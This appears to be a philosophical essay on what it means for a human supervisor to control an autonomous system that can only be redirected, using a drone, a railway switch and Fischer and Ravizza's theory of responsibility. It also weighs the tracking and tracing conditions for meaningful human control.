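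A contrastive account of control includes the alternative to the outcome. Jonathan Schaffer proposed that causal claims have the full form "*c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**". Claims about control can have a similar form. At a given moment, a supervisor controls A rather than B if one action available then would lead to A and another would lead to B. At minute 3, the supervisor controls whether the drone lands at the nearest site rather than the middle one. At minute 15, the supervisor no longer controls that, but still controls whether the drone lands at the nearest site rather than at no site at all. The supervisor never controls whether the drone comes down rather than staying up past minute 30. Claims 2 and 3 seemed to conflict because they left out different alternatives.

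McDonnell reaches similar verdicts while keeping Davidson's view that there is a single event. In one example, Susan steals a bicycle from a shop where she also wanted a pair of skis, and the police arrest her. Her *stealing* the bicycle caused the arrest, but her stealing the *bicycle* did not, since she would also have been arrested for stealing the skis. On McDonnell's account, the emphasis changes which possible events count as versions of the one theft. Similarly, what counts as a version of the drone's landing would depend on who is asking.

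For judging supervisors, it therefore makes little difference whether we describe what they control as facts, contrasts, or events that count as the same or different depending on context, because somebody always has to decide which alternatives count. Contrasts have the practical advantage that the alternatives are part of the claim, so other people can dispute them.

### The engineer at the switch

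Ned Hall published the standard test case in 2000. An engineer standing beside a railway switch flips it as a train approaches, sending the train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin farther on, and the train arrives at its destination just as it would have otherwise.

Philosophers disagree about whether the flip caused the arrival. Carolina Sartorio, quoted in *Difference making* (2024), argues that flipping makes no difference to the arrival and only helps to determine the route. Her argument relies on the principle that if something caused an effect, its absence would not have caused the same effect. Flipping the switch and leaving it alone are equally good candidates for causes of the arrival, so neither is a cause. In *How to Trace a Causal Process*, Gallow develops a theory of causation that upholds this principle. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and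 Bareinboim (2026) reach the same verdict about an electrical switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights a lamp. On their account, the switch "merely reroutes an inevitable outcome".

Lewis (2004) takes the other side in *Causation as Influence*. In his examples, one party, Black, tries to stop another, Red, from winning, but Red responds and wins anyway. Black's move works like a switch because it determines which of two paths leads to Red's victory, and Lewis concludes that the move was among the causes of that victory. He argues that historians trace causes in this way and know that actions can have results nobody wanted.

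Control is easier to judge than causation. Even if Lewis is right, Black did not control who won, since Black was going to lose either way. Yablo (2000), in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, discusses another of Hall's cases, where the difference between causing and controlling is clearer. Suzy kisses Billy, who walks home whistling a tune. Without the kiss, he would have run some errands, heard the same tune in a shop and whistled it anyway. Yablo doubts that a railway switch causes what happens after the tracks rejoin, but he is sure that the kiss was one of the causes of the whistling. Suzy still had no control over whether Billy would whistle the tune. Causing an outcome is therefore not enough to control it, and we can judge control without settling the dispute about switches. The engineer controls which of the two tracks the train takes, but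 not whether it arrives.

Suppose the left-hand track is longer, so that a train sent along it arrives at 12:10 instead of noon. It may seem that the engineer controls the arrival only if a later arrival would have been a different event. Lewis earlier made a similar point about a doctor who keeps a patient alive until 4:12, when the patient would otherwise have died at 4:08. If a death at a different time were a different death, the doctor would have caused the death at 4:12, a conclusion Lewis found unacceptable. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, replies that the length of the delay is irrelevant. Even if the doctor gains the patient a year, so that the later death is surely a different one, calling the doctor its cause sounds just as bad.

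Hall's reply suggests that the identity of the event matters little here, and the same seems true of control. If the train carries a tourist with the whole day free and a courier with a donor heart that surgeons need by 12:05, the engineer controls whether the heart arrives in time, but not whether the tourist arrives that day. Both judgments concern the same two possible arrivals, and neither depends on whether these would have been one event or two.

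In a variant with a worker on each track, the train will kill whichever of them is in its way. The engineer controls whether it kills Ana or Ben, but not whether it kills somebody. Whether the engineer could be responsible for an unavoidable death is a separate question. Philosophers who count events coarsely and those who count them finely would agree that Ana's death and Ben's death are different events, since different people would die in different places. Yet the engineer can prevent "Ana's death" but not "a worker's death". Much of the difficulty about redirection therefore remains even when everyone agrees on how to count events, and it comes from how people group possible outcomes.

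In the fourth version, both tracks are empty and equally long and safe. The engineer still controls whether the train goes right rather than left, but nobody has a reason to demand this control, and a regulation requiring it would protect no one. An inspector who found that the engineer "can intervene in the train's movement" would be correct in all four versions.

### Fragile events and slight influences

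Treating events as fragile avoids the need to choose contrasts. An event is fragile if a slight change in its timing or manner would have put a different event in its place. If the drone's landing was fragile, claim 2 is false, because any other order would have produced a different landing, and so the supervisor could make a difference to whether this one occurred.

Fragility appealed to theorists of causation because it seemed to solve another problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so whether the bottle shattered did not depend on Suzy, even though she plainly caused it to shatter. If the shattering was fragile, the later one would have been a different event, so the actual one did depend on Suzy's throw.

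Lewis objects that people do not normally think of events as fragile. He once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted the same event to happen later. He also objects that fragility creates many spurious causes. If a full stomach slows a poison, the victim's dinner counts as a cause of the death. A distant planet's gravity very slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, so the planet counts as a cause of the shattering.

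Control is just as easy to have if events are fragile. Suppose a resident near the landing site turns on a patio heater, and the warm air shifts the drone's touchdown by a millimetre. If the landing was fragile, the resident could make a difference to whether it occurred, and so passes the test in claim 1 as easily as the supervisor does. A manufacturer could meet a requirement of human control over a missile strike by letting the operator delay the missile by a hundredth of a second, because the delayed strike would count as a different event even if it hit the same place and caused the same casualties.

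Lewis concludes that the question of how much change makes a new event has no determinate answer, and he builds a theory that does not need one. He calls the very specific ways an event might have gone its "alterations". One event influences another if varying the first across a substantial range of its alterations, not too distant from what actually happened, would have varied the second. This is like examining an unfamiliar machine by wiggling one part and watching which others move. Influence comes in degrees, depending on how many alterations there are and how much they differ.

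This comes closer to what a supervisor does. Different orders would land the drone in widely separated parts of the town, while different heater settings would move its landing point by millimetres, so the supervisor has far more influence than the heater. But Lewis designed influence as an account of causation, and how much of it someone has is a poor guide to whether they have the control people want. One supervisor might be able to land the drone at any of a thousand points along a crowded street, while another could choose only between the street and an empty field. The first might have more influence, measured by the number of alterations, but only the second could keep the people in the street safe.

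McDonnell's *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* defends fragility against the charge that it admits too many causes. Critics of fragile events object that a dog barking in the distance would become a cause of a window's breaking, because the sound makes the glass vibrate imperceptibly. McDonnell replies that Lewis set out to analyse causation in a broad sense that includes every factor, however unimportant, and that the bark is a cause in this sense because it altered the breaking. The result seems absurd only because people switch to asking about a particular difference, such as the difference between the window breaking and not breaking. McDonnell calls the broad notion "making a contribution" and the selective one "making a difference".

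Another of McDonnell's examples is a firing squad of eight, each of whom fires a fatal shot. Every member contributes to the prisoner's death, but no single member makes the difference between the prisoner's dying and not dying. McDonnell adds that, strictly, nothing could make that difference, because the prisoner is mortal. When people say that the squad as a whole made the difference, they are implicitly restricting which deaths count. Similarly, "The supervisor can't stop the drone from coming down" implicitly refers only to the next half hour, because every drone comes down eventually.

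This is a persuasive defence of fragility in the theory of causes, but it does not make fragility more useful for control. People who demand human control want someone who can make a particular difference, and the resident with the heater only contributes. McDonnell's distinction is still helpful because, on the selective notion, people's interests determine which difference is in question, but who or what made that difference is then an objective matter.

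### Control under some description

If people can choose contrasts freely, they can almost always find a description under which somebody is in control. A gunner whose shell is already in the air still controls whether it lands while the gunner is standing or sitting. The manufacturer of a weapon that selects its own targets could truthfully say that the operator controls whether it strikes at 3:00 or 3:01. A critic might conclude that claims of control depend only on how they are worded.

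We can exclude the gunner's case without mentioning purposes. Lewis requires that a theory of causation not specify events in an "overly extrinsic" way, and the gunner's posture is not part of the shell's landing. But this requirement does not exclude the manufacturer's claim, because the minute at which a weapon strikes is part of the strike.

A better reply is to let the purpose of the control fix the contrast, before anyone examines what the supervisor can do. For the drone, different purposes give different results:

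| Purpose of the control | Contrast | When the supervisor controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people on the ground safe | Landing at one of the three sites rather than elsewhere | Until minute 20 |
| Bringing a parcel to a customer beside the middle site | Landing there rather than anywhere else | Until minute 12 |
| Clearing the airspace within five minutes of an order | Being down within five minutes rather than later | Never |

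The answers differ because they respond to different questions. Once someone has stated the purpose of human control, neither the supervisor's opinion nor the manufacturer's affects the answer. If the manufacturer's weapon is supposed to be under human control so that it does not hit civilians, the operator's choice between 3:00 and 3:01 counts only if it can determine whether the weapon hits civilians, as it might if a bus is due to pass at 3:01.

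Lee and Bareinboim defend a similar position about causation. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server that keeps only the first to arrive, and Alice's arrives first. If the question is why the server holds Alice's file, only Alice's sending it was a cause. If the question about the same events is why the server holds any file at all, both sendings were causes, because either would have been enough. They argue that fragility becomes a problem only when someone distinguishes outcomes more finely than the question requires, and that a formal model at least makes explicit how finely outcomes are being distinguished. They report that Hall once called it "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a model, but they consider this relativity an advantage.

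Hall's complaint has some force against a theory of causation, since one might expect the cause of a fire not to depend on anyone's model. But people demand meaningful human control for a purpose, and that purpose should affect whether they have it, so the complaint has less force against a theory of such control.

The critic is still partly right, because people can manipulate purposes too. A company might find out what its operators can do and then claim that this was always the aim. Starting from losses that the stakeholders have named, as System-Theoretic Process Analysis does, partly guards against this. A purpose may also be too vague to settle the contrast. "Keeping people safe" doesn't specify whether a landing that breaks a window counts as a failure, so somebody has to decide that in a contract, a technical standard or a law.

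### Sets of possible outcomes

A more sceptical reader may think the whole discussion of events a distraction. On this view, one should list the possible outcomes, write down which of them each available action could lead to, and stop there. For the drone, the list might be

*O* = {nearest, middle, farthest, elsewhere}

where "elsewhere" means a landing outside the three sites. A supervisor controls whether the outcome falls in set *X* rather than set *Y* if one available action has all its possible results in *X* and another has all its possible results in *Y*, where *X* and *Y* have no outcome in common. At minute 3, the supervisor controls {nearest} rather than {middle}. "The drone comes down" corresponds to the whole of *O*, and no action has a result outside it. The puzzle disappears because {nearest} and *O* are different sets, and nobody will be tempted to identify them.

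This approach also works under uncertainty. Suppose that a gusty headwind starts at minute 11. The supervisor can still order the drone to the middle site, but with only one minute of battery to spare it may fall short, so the possible results of that order are {middle, elsewhere}. No action now guarantees the middle site, so the supervisor no longer controls whether the drone lands there rather than elsewhere. Asking whether two landings would have been the same event does not help with this.

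Theories of causation have moved in the same direction. In *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, Hitchcock (2001) represents what happens with variables, which may have many possible values, and equations for how they depend on one another. A variable could represent whether a bottle shatters, or the different ways it might shatter. To test whether one variable affects another along a particular route, Hitchcock holds the variables on all other routes at their actual values, changes the first variable and checks whether the second changes.

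One can apply this test to the engineer. Let *S* be 1 if the engineer flips the switch and 0 otherwise, let *R* and *L* be 1 if the train takes the right-hand or left-hand track, and let *A* be 1 if it arrives. Then

*R* = *S*, *L* = 1 − *S*, *A* = max(*R*, *L*)

In the actual case, *S* = 1, *R* = 1, *L* = 0 and *A* = 1. We test the route through the right-hand track by holding *L* at 0 and changing *S* to 0. Then *R* = 0 and *A* = 0, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival. If we replace *R* and *L* with a single variable, *T*, whose value is either "left" or "right", the train arrives either way. The arrival then does not depend on *T*, and the flip no longer counts as a cause. Both models describe the same railway, but the results differ because only the first model allows for a train on neither track, which the test requires. Hitchcock accepts that the choice of variables is partly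 pragmatic, and that a model should leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously.

The set-based account of control is steadier, because the engineer can do nothing in either model to prevent the train from arriving. Dividing the outcomes more finely also never removes a contrast that a supervisor already controls, although it may add new ones. If the supervisor controls whether the drone lands at the nearest site rather than the middle one, dividing both sites into square metres doesn't change that. Describing the steps of a process, as well as its outcomes, more coarsely or finely raises a harder, formal question about what a supervisor can guarantee.

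The sceptic is therefore right that nobody needs to know whether the drone's coming down and its landing at the nearest site were one event. But somebody still has to list the outcomes, and set theory doesn't determine which ones to include. If the only entry is "on the ground", the supervisor controls nothing. If there is an entry for every square metre, the supervisor controls thousands of contrasts, nearly all useless. Even the sensible-looking list of just the three sites would make the supervisor appear to have no choice left at minute 15, and at minute 25 it would omit what is about to happen.

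## Control without the power to prevent

A supervisor who can only redirect a process controls which of several outcomes occurs, but not whether any of them occurs. This matters when people demand human control to keep somebody responsible, because it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not have prevented. Many philosophers of free will doubt that responsibility depends on the power to prevent. One influential theory describes a kind of control that does not require this power, and writers on autonomous machines have adapted the theory to explain meaningful human control.

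### Guidance and regulative control

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. People have regulative control if they could have chosen and done something else. They have guidance control if they steer their own behaviour in the right way in the actual course of events, whether or not they could have done anything else.

Fischer's best-known illustration is a driving-school car with two sets of controls. The learner decides to turn right and steers the car round the corner. The instructor also wants to go right and does nothing, but would have taken over and turned the car right if the learner had begun to steer anywhere else. The learner has no regulative control over whether the car turns right, because it would have done so whatever the learner did. But the learner does guide the car, as in an ordinary car.

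The instructor resembles a supervisor who can override a machine. The instructor could have turned the car left, and so had regulative control over its direction, but did not steer on this occasion.

Guidance control requires that the action come from a mechanism that responds to reasons, and that the mechanism be the agent's own. A mechanism is whatever process produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation, a phobia or somebody's interference with the agent's brain. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the mechanism the same, imagine that the agent has a reason to act differently, and ask whether the agent would do so. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) required only "weak" responsiveness, meaning that the agent would act differently in at least one possible scenario with the same laws of nature. Their later "moderate" version requires the agent to recognise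 a suitable pattern of reasons, but still sets a much weaker requirement for acting on them.

This standard is easy to meet. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss Alfred Mele's case of Fred, who is so afraid of leaving his house that he has stayed indoors for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would run outside if the house were on fire, so he would act on at least one reason to leave. Fischer and Ravizza count Fred as morally responsible for staying at home, though they are not inclined to blame him. Fischer later became open to requiring more responsiveness than Fred has.

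Supervisors can be like Fred. Suppose the delivery drone's flight computer recommends landing sites and the supervisor always presses "accept". The supervisor passes the weak test because they would refuse if the computer recommended the roof of the control room. But a town that wants a supervisor presumably wants one who would also refuse a site beside a school that has just let out.

The other condition, ownership, depends on how people see themselves. They make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which means that they see that their choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects, and base both beliefs on evidence. A sailor who knows that the rudder is broken and that steering has no effect does not meet this condition for the boat's direction. Fischer and Ravizza also describe Judith, who has always been peaceful until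 scientists secretly implant a strong desire to be violent in her, and she hits a friend. They hold that Judith is not responsible, because she has not taken responsibility for the mechanism that now produces her behaviour.

### Responsibility for inevitable outcomes

A supervisor has to answer for outcomes as well as actions. Two cases from Fischer and Ravizza show why inevitable outcomes are difficult. In "Assassin", Sam shoots a mayor for his own reasons. Sam does not know that his friend Jack has put a device in his brain that would have made him shoot if he had wavered. He never wavers, so the device does nothing. Sam could not have prevented the shooting, but he seems responsible for it.

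In "Missile", Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan can deflect it to a less populated part of the city but cannot keep it from hitting Washington. If she deflects it, she seems responsible for which area it hits, but not for the fact that Washington is bombed. Joan is in almost the same position as the drone's supervisor.

Fischer and Ravizza use these cases to argue against two rival theories. Peter van Inwagen held that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it, a condition that wrongly excuses Sam. Robert Heinaman held that people are responsible for whatever their knowing and intentional acts help to explain. But if Sam's shot helps to explain the mayor's death, Joan's act equally helps to explain the bombing of Washington, so Heinaman's theory wrongly makes her responsible for the bombing.

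Fischer and Ravizza call the disputed outcomes consequence-universals. A consequence-universal, such as the fact that the mayor is shot, can come about in different ways. A consequence-particular includes its causal path, so if Jack's device had made Sam shoot, a different consequence-particular would have occurred. Sam could have avoided the actual consequence-particular by wavering, but the mayor would still have been shot.

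Their own test has two stages, one from reasons to bodily movement and the other from movement to outcome. Suppose a person does *A* through a mechanism of type *M*, and *A* leads to outcome *C* through a process of type *P*. The whole sequence is responsive if there is some other action *A\** such that:

1. in some possible scenario, a mechanism of type *M* operates, the person has a reason to do *A\**, and the person does *A\**; and
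2. if the person did *A\**, a process of type *P* took place, and no "triggering event" occurred that did not actually occur, then *C* would not occur.

A triggering event is one that would start a chain of causes leading to *C*. In Sam's case, the device's intervention would have been a triggering event, but it never happened, so the test leaves it out. Without it, the mayor would have survived if Sam had not fired, so the sequence is responsive. Leaving out events that never happened makes no difference in Joan's case, because the missile really is on its way. People are responsible for an outcome if the sequence is responsive, they know enough about what they are doing, and they did not bring it about solely because they believed it was inevitable.

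Joan's case also shows that responsibility for an outcome does not automatically extend to a larger set of outcomes that contains it. Joan is responsible for the missile's hitting one district. She is not responsible for its hitting that district or some other district, because the districts make up the whole city and she is not responsible for the city's being bombed.

### Applying the test to the drone

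Suppose that at minute 3 the supervisor, after deliberating, orders the drone to the nearest site, where it lands at minute 13. If the supervisor had learned of a picnic there, the same kind of deliberation could have led to an order for the middle site, where the drone would then have landed. Under the test, the supervisor is therefore clearly responsible for the drone's landing at the nearest site.

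It is less clear whether the supervisor is responsible for the fact that the drone comes down within the half hour. Orders to the other sites would also have brought it down in that time, but the supervisor could have sent no order and left the drone to circle until the battery ran out. In the actual flight the battery never ran out, because the drone landed with 17 minutes of charge left. If running out would have been a triggering event, the test excludes it, so the drone stays in the air in the imagined case and the supervisor is responsible for its coming down, as Sam is for the shooting. But if we treat the draining of the battery as a process already under way, like the missile's flight, the drone comes down whatever the supervisor does, and the supervisor is not responsible for its coming down.

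This could matter in practice if, for example, the town forbids drones to land within its limits and all three sites are inside them. Under one description the supervisor is responsible for breaking the ban, and under the other only the people who launched the drone are.

Treating the draining as a process already under way seems better, since the battery was losing charge throughout the flight, while Jack's device only stood ready. Fischer and Ravizza do not settle the matter. They regard a lightning strike as initiating a fire even though earlier events in the atmosphere led to it, and they accept that what counts as "initiating" depends on context. Under their remaining condition, an ordinary supervisor who brings the drone down only because it has to come down somewhere is not responsible for its coming down, however we describe the battery. But the condition does not excuse a supervisor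 who wanted to break the ban and would have landed in the town even with unlimited charge.

The test also assumes that one person's action produces the outcome. If two assassins fire fatal shots at the same moment, neither could have prevented the death by holding back, because the other actually fires. Fischer and Ravizza suggest setting the other shot aside when judging each assassin. Brown, in *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences*, objects that their account fails even for ordinary outcomes that several people determine together. This is a serious problem for supervised machines because a supervisor's order and a programmer's default setting might each be enough to send the drone to the same site.

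### What the test holds fixed

The test holds the types of mechanism and process fixed, so someone has to decide what belongs to each type. Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no worked-out theory of this. They rely on distinctions they find intuitive, such as the one between ordinary and manipulated deliberation. They try to apply these consistently, and ask readers to judge the theory by how well it resolves hard cases.

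It is intuitively unclear whether the supervisor who always presses "accept" has control. If the mechanism is "deciding about a recommendation", it responds to reasons, because the supervisor sometimes reads the screen properly and would then notice a warning about the school. If it is "pressing accept within two seconds of the prompt", hardly any warning would make a difference. Both descriptions are true, but the mechanism may count as less responsive to reasons the more finely we describe it.

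Fischer and Ravizza reply, in part, that a vague theory suits a vague subject. If people are unsure who is responsible exactly when they are unsure how to classify the process, the theory is vague in the right places. This is a fair defence of a philosophical account of blame. It is less helpful to an inspector, who must decide before any accident whether a control room is good enough and can choose a convenient description of the process.

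Carl Ginet proposed to drop mechanisms and ask instead whether the agent, as he or she actually was, would have responded to reasons. Fischer found the idea attractive but suspected that the same difficulty would return, because we would need to distinguish the agent as he or she actually was from the agent in other scenarios. For the supervisor, we would have to decide whether being tired and hurried that evening was part of "the supervisor as he or she actually was". Ginet's proposal also concerns only the first stage of the test, so it does not settle whether the draining battery is part of the process that leads from the order to the landing.

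Ginet's other suggestion is more useful. He holds people responsible only for what they could have avoided. In cases like "Assassin", that includes the bullet's striking the mayor as it did, but not the mayor's death. Ginet thinks this makes the killer just as reprehensible as responsibility for the death would. Fischer finds it odd that someone could be responsible for how a death happened but not for the death. He thinks that if understanding one fact involves understanding another, a person can't plausibly be responsible for only the first.

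But his own theory has a similar result for Joan. She is responsible for the missile hitting a particular part of Washington but not for it hitting Washington, even though anyone who understands that the first happened understands that the second did too. The oddity disappears if we say that she is responsible for the missile hitting that part *rather than another part of the city*. Fischer concedes that his dispute with Ginet may make no difference in practice, and it seems to make very little difference for supervisors who can only redirect a process.

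The power to prevent an outcome does matter when a supervisor fails to act. In "Sharks", John sees a child drowning and believes he could easily save the child, but does not bother. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. In "Penned-In Sharks", the sharks are in a pen, and a man would have released them if John had jumped in. Fischer and Ravizza hold John responsible for not saving the child only when the sharks are penned in, because the release is a triggering event that never happened. Ginet sees no difference in John's control between the two cases and holds him responsible in neither.

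Suppose a supervisor doesn't bother to order the drone away from a crowd. In one version, the radio link is already dead. In the other, the flight computer would have rejected the order. Fischer and Ravizza's approach suggests that the supervisor is responsible for the drone's reaching the crowd only in the second version. But the crowd is equally unprotected in both. If the purpose of human control is to prevent harm, an inspector should fail both systems, regardless of who is responsible.

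### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted the two conditions of guidance control to machines, which they treat as part of the mechanism through which people act. Responsiveness to reasons becomes "tracking", which requires the whole system, including people and machines, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Ownership becomes "tracing", which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects.

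Tracking requires more than a record of good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if their belief would have changed had the facts been different. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a drone that avoids children only because its map marks the playgrounds might never hurt a child in testing, but it does not track the presence of children.

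The word "tracing" comes from cases such as a drunk driver who can no longer control the car but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people, and insist that the same person have both the understanding and the accountability. If programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

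Fischer has since been willing to drop the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. He was responding to another of Mele's cases, in which Phil becomes convinced that nobody is ever responsible for anything but otherwise seems a normal, responsible person. The case for keeping the requirement is stronger for supervisors, because someone who does not expect to be held responsible for what a drone does may not watch it carefully.

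Neither condition explicitly requires the ability to stop or redirect anything. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might be under meaningful human control if planners have given it a separate lane. The conditions also allow control for bad aims. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both.

Counting the machine as part of the mechanism also changes what it has to do. In Fischer and Ravizza's test, the flight computer belongs to the second stage, between the supervisor's movement and the landing. There it only has to be sensitive to the order, so a perfectly obedient computer passes. In the adapted theory, the computer belongs to the mechanism, which has to respond to reasons. Obedience is not enough if neither the supervisor nor the computer can detect people at a landing site. Where the theory draws the boundary between mechanism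 and process therefore affects whether a simple, obedient machine is under control.

### Tracking a plan and ignoring an intention

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human but don't specify whether they must be those of the operator, or could also be those of designers or legislators. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders reasons on a "proximity scale" by how close they are to a system's behaviour. Simple intentions, such as braking or steering right, are nearest. Plans, such as getting home, are farther away, and social norms and values are farthest. Distant reasons tend to be more complex and to affect behaviour through nearer ones.

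A system can follow a person's plan while acting against or without their immediate intentions. Train passengers carry out a plan to reach a city, although they have no influence over the train's speed or route. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also imagine Lucy, who drives home through fog in a highly automated car. She intends to keep going straight, unaware that a wrecked car is blocking her lane. Her car swerves around the wreck, which goes against her immediate intention but fits her plan to get home safely.

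A car can also respond to its driver's near intentions, such as braking, but fail to follow the driver's broader plan. In 2016 a Tesla on its "autopilot" setting hit a lorry, and the driver died. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, but it detected neither the lorry nor the driver's inability to intervene, so it failed to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control.

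As an illustration, they give two rules for a designer:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that rule 1 allows.

In another story, John tries to drive past an accident, but his car stops and disables the controls because he has a legal duty to help. The car overrides John's plan as well as his intention. It is hardly under John's control, though it may be under society's. Anyone who claims that a system tracks human reasons therefore needs to say whose reasons they are and at what level.

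Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that other rules could give drivers more freedom. Distance is also a poor guide to importance. A delivery company's long-term aim of saving on landing fees is more distant than a supervisor's intention to pay a fee and avoid a noisy crowd, but few people would want the company's aim to prevail just because it is more distant.

Suppose again that the drone is at minute 13 and the battery reading lags. The supervisor orders the drone to the middle site, which is already out of reach. A flight computer with an accurate reading could reject the order and go to the nearest site, following the plan to land safely. The supervisor would probably be grateful. But suppose the middle site is still just within reach, and the supervisor chose it because a football match has begun at the nearest one. If the computer rejects the order to preserve a safety margin, it may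 endanger the players the supervisor was trying to protect. An intention often reflects information that the plan does not, so a machine that overrides intentions needs access to the reasons behind them.

### Whose reasons, and whether they settle the matter

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this approach confuses two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is one that somebody acts on, such as a belief that it will rain. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as the fact that it will rain. Intentions and plans are not reasons, and may be mistaken. Drug addicts also act on motivating reasons, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. Veluwenkamp concludes that a system must track normative reasons if meaningful human control is to draw its plausibility from theories like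 Fischer and Ravizza's.

This creates a problem about responsibility. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, so a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If children are playing at the nearest site, that is a reason for the supervisor, the programmer and the mayor to keep the drone away. So if the drone avoids the site, that does not show which of them controls it or is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp considers rejecting such moral theories, or returning to motivating reasons, but prefers to leave responsibility entirely to tracing. This seems right, since a drone could respond perfectly to the facts and it could still be unclear who is responsible for it.

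Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects to having a system track only normative reasons. In one example, a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will gamble away a child's college fund. It seems wrong for the car to refuse, even though there are excellent reasons against the trip. One remedy is to define in advance which moral considerations a system may take into account. The car could then refuse to drive across a lawn without evaluating its passenger's choice of destination.

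Kozlovski's main argument is that reasons often do not single out one best option. In an example from Joseph Raz, someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but it usually would not. In such cases, requiring a system to track reasons does not determine what it should do. One drone might land near a few walkers and another might fly over a school to reach an empty field, and both could be responding to all the relevant reasons.

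Kozlovski argues that the proximity scale does not solve this, because giving every reason a numerical value would require a unit of measurement that may not exist. An officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny cannot calculate the right balance of justice and expedience. This criticism is partly misplaced, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and reasons can be ordered without a unit. But the problem remains for reasons at the same distance, such as the walkers' safety and the pupils' safety.

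Underdetermination also affects tracing. If a system recommends one patient for an organ when it could reasonably have recommended another, a doctor cannot justify the decision by citing a single factor in the chosen patient's favour. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future work but mentions some possibilities. Designers could arbitrarily make the standard of comparison more precise, or a system could refer such cases to a person. Ruth Chang has argued that people can create a reason for an option by committing to it.

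Referring these cases to a person would give a redirecting supervisor a real job. When the reasons do not settle where the drone should land, the supervisor decides and can answer for the decision. But if such cases are common, constant referrals could make a system hard to use, and each minute the drone waits uses charge and may remove a landing option.

### Control through limits set beforehand

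Wood (2026) goes further and argues that a system can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can intervene in it. The people who deploy it can control it by limiting beforehand where, when and how it operates. Wood's main concern is weapons, but one of the arguments is about a thermostat.

Suppose Wood sets an office thermostat to 72°F (22°C). The thermostat then turns the heating and cooling on and off, but Wood controls it. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This is a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat has no access to that reason and so does not track it. Wood also imagines a more autonomous thermostat that learns to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to its owner. When Wood wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, which is bad for the colleague. Wood argues that the thermostat is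 still under meaningful human control, even if Wood can change the setting only early in the morning. The failure is Wood's own, perhaps for forgetting about the colleague.

This is a good objection to the view that a system must track every relevant moral reason. It is especially strong against Veluwenkamp's version, because the colleague's condition is a normative reason whether or not Wood remembers it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer it, because they treat people as part of the system and allow it to track the aims of the person who deploys it, even when those aims are bad. The thermostat does track Wood's aim of being comfortable. The case is therefore a stronger objection to a demanding interpretation of tracking than to tracking itself.

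Wood's conclusion also depends on when the control takes place. In the early morning, Wood controls whether the room will be warm or cold at the time of the meeting, but by the afternoon nobody does. The earlier control may be enough to make Wood responsible, but it doesn't help if the colleague starts shivering. Unlike Wood in the afternoon, a supervisor who can still redirect the process is able to respond to a problem when it arises.

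Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out their users' will, from "will-offloading" ones, and holds that will-extending systems are inherently under meaningful human control. A drone that the supervisor programmed to go to the nearest site at minute 19 seems to extend the supervisor's will. A drone told to choose whichever site it rates best seems to take over part of the decision. But if the supervisor decided only that the drone should "land somewhere safe", the second drone also carries out the supervisor's decision. Whether a system extends someone's will therefore depends on how finely we describe what that person decided.

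### What a redirecting supervisor is responsible for

A supervisor who can only redirect a system can have enough control to be responsible for choosing among the outcomes that were still open. The supervisor must also have known, or been in a position to know, what the alternatives were, and have decided through a process that could respond to the relevant reasons. Someone who sends the drone to the nearest site at minute 3 is responsible for its landing there rather than at the middle site. Any responsibility for the drone having to land in the town at all lies with whoever launched it.

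Supervisors can also be responsible for an outcome because of what they neglected to do earlier, when they had more options. Suppose the supervisor watches television until minute 22, when it is too late for anyone to land the drone at any of the three sites, and the drone then comes down in a street. The supervisor could have landed it at one of the sites at minute 19, and is responsible for the landing in the street because of that neglect. If a colleague takes over at minute 22 and steers the drone to an emptier street, the colleague, like Joan, is responsible only for its landing in that street rather than another.

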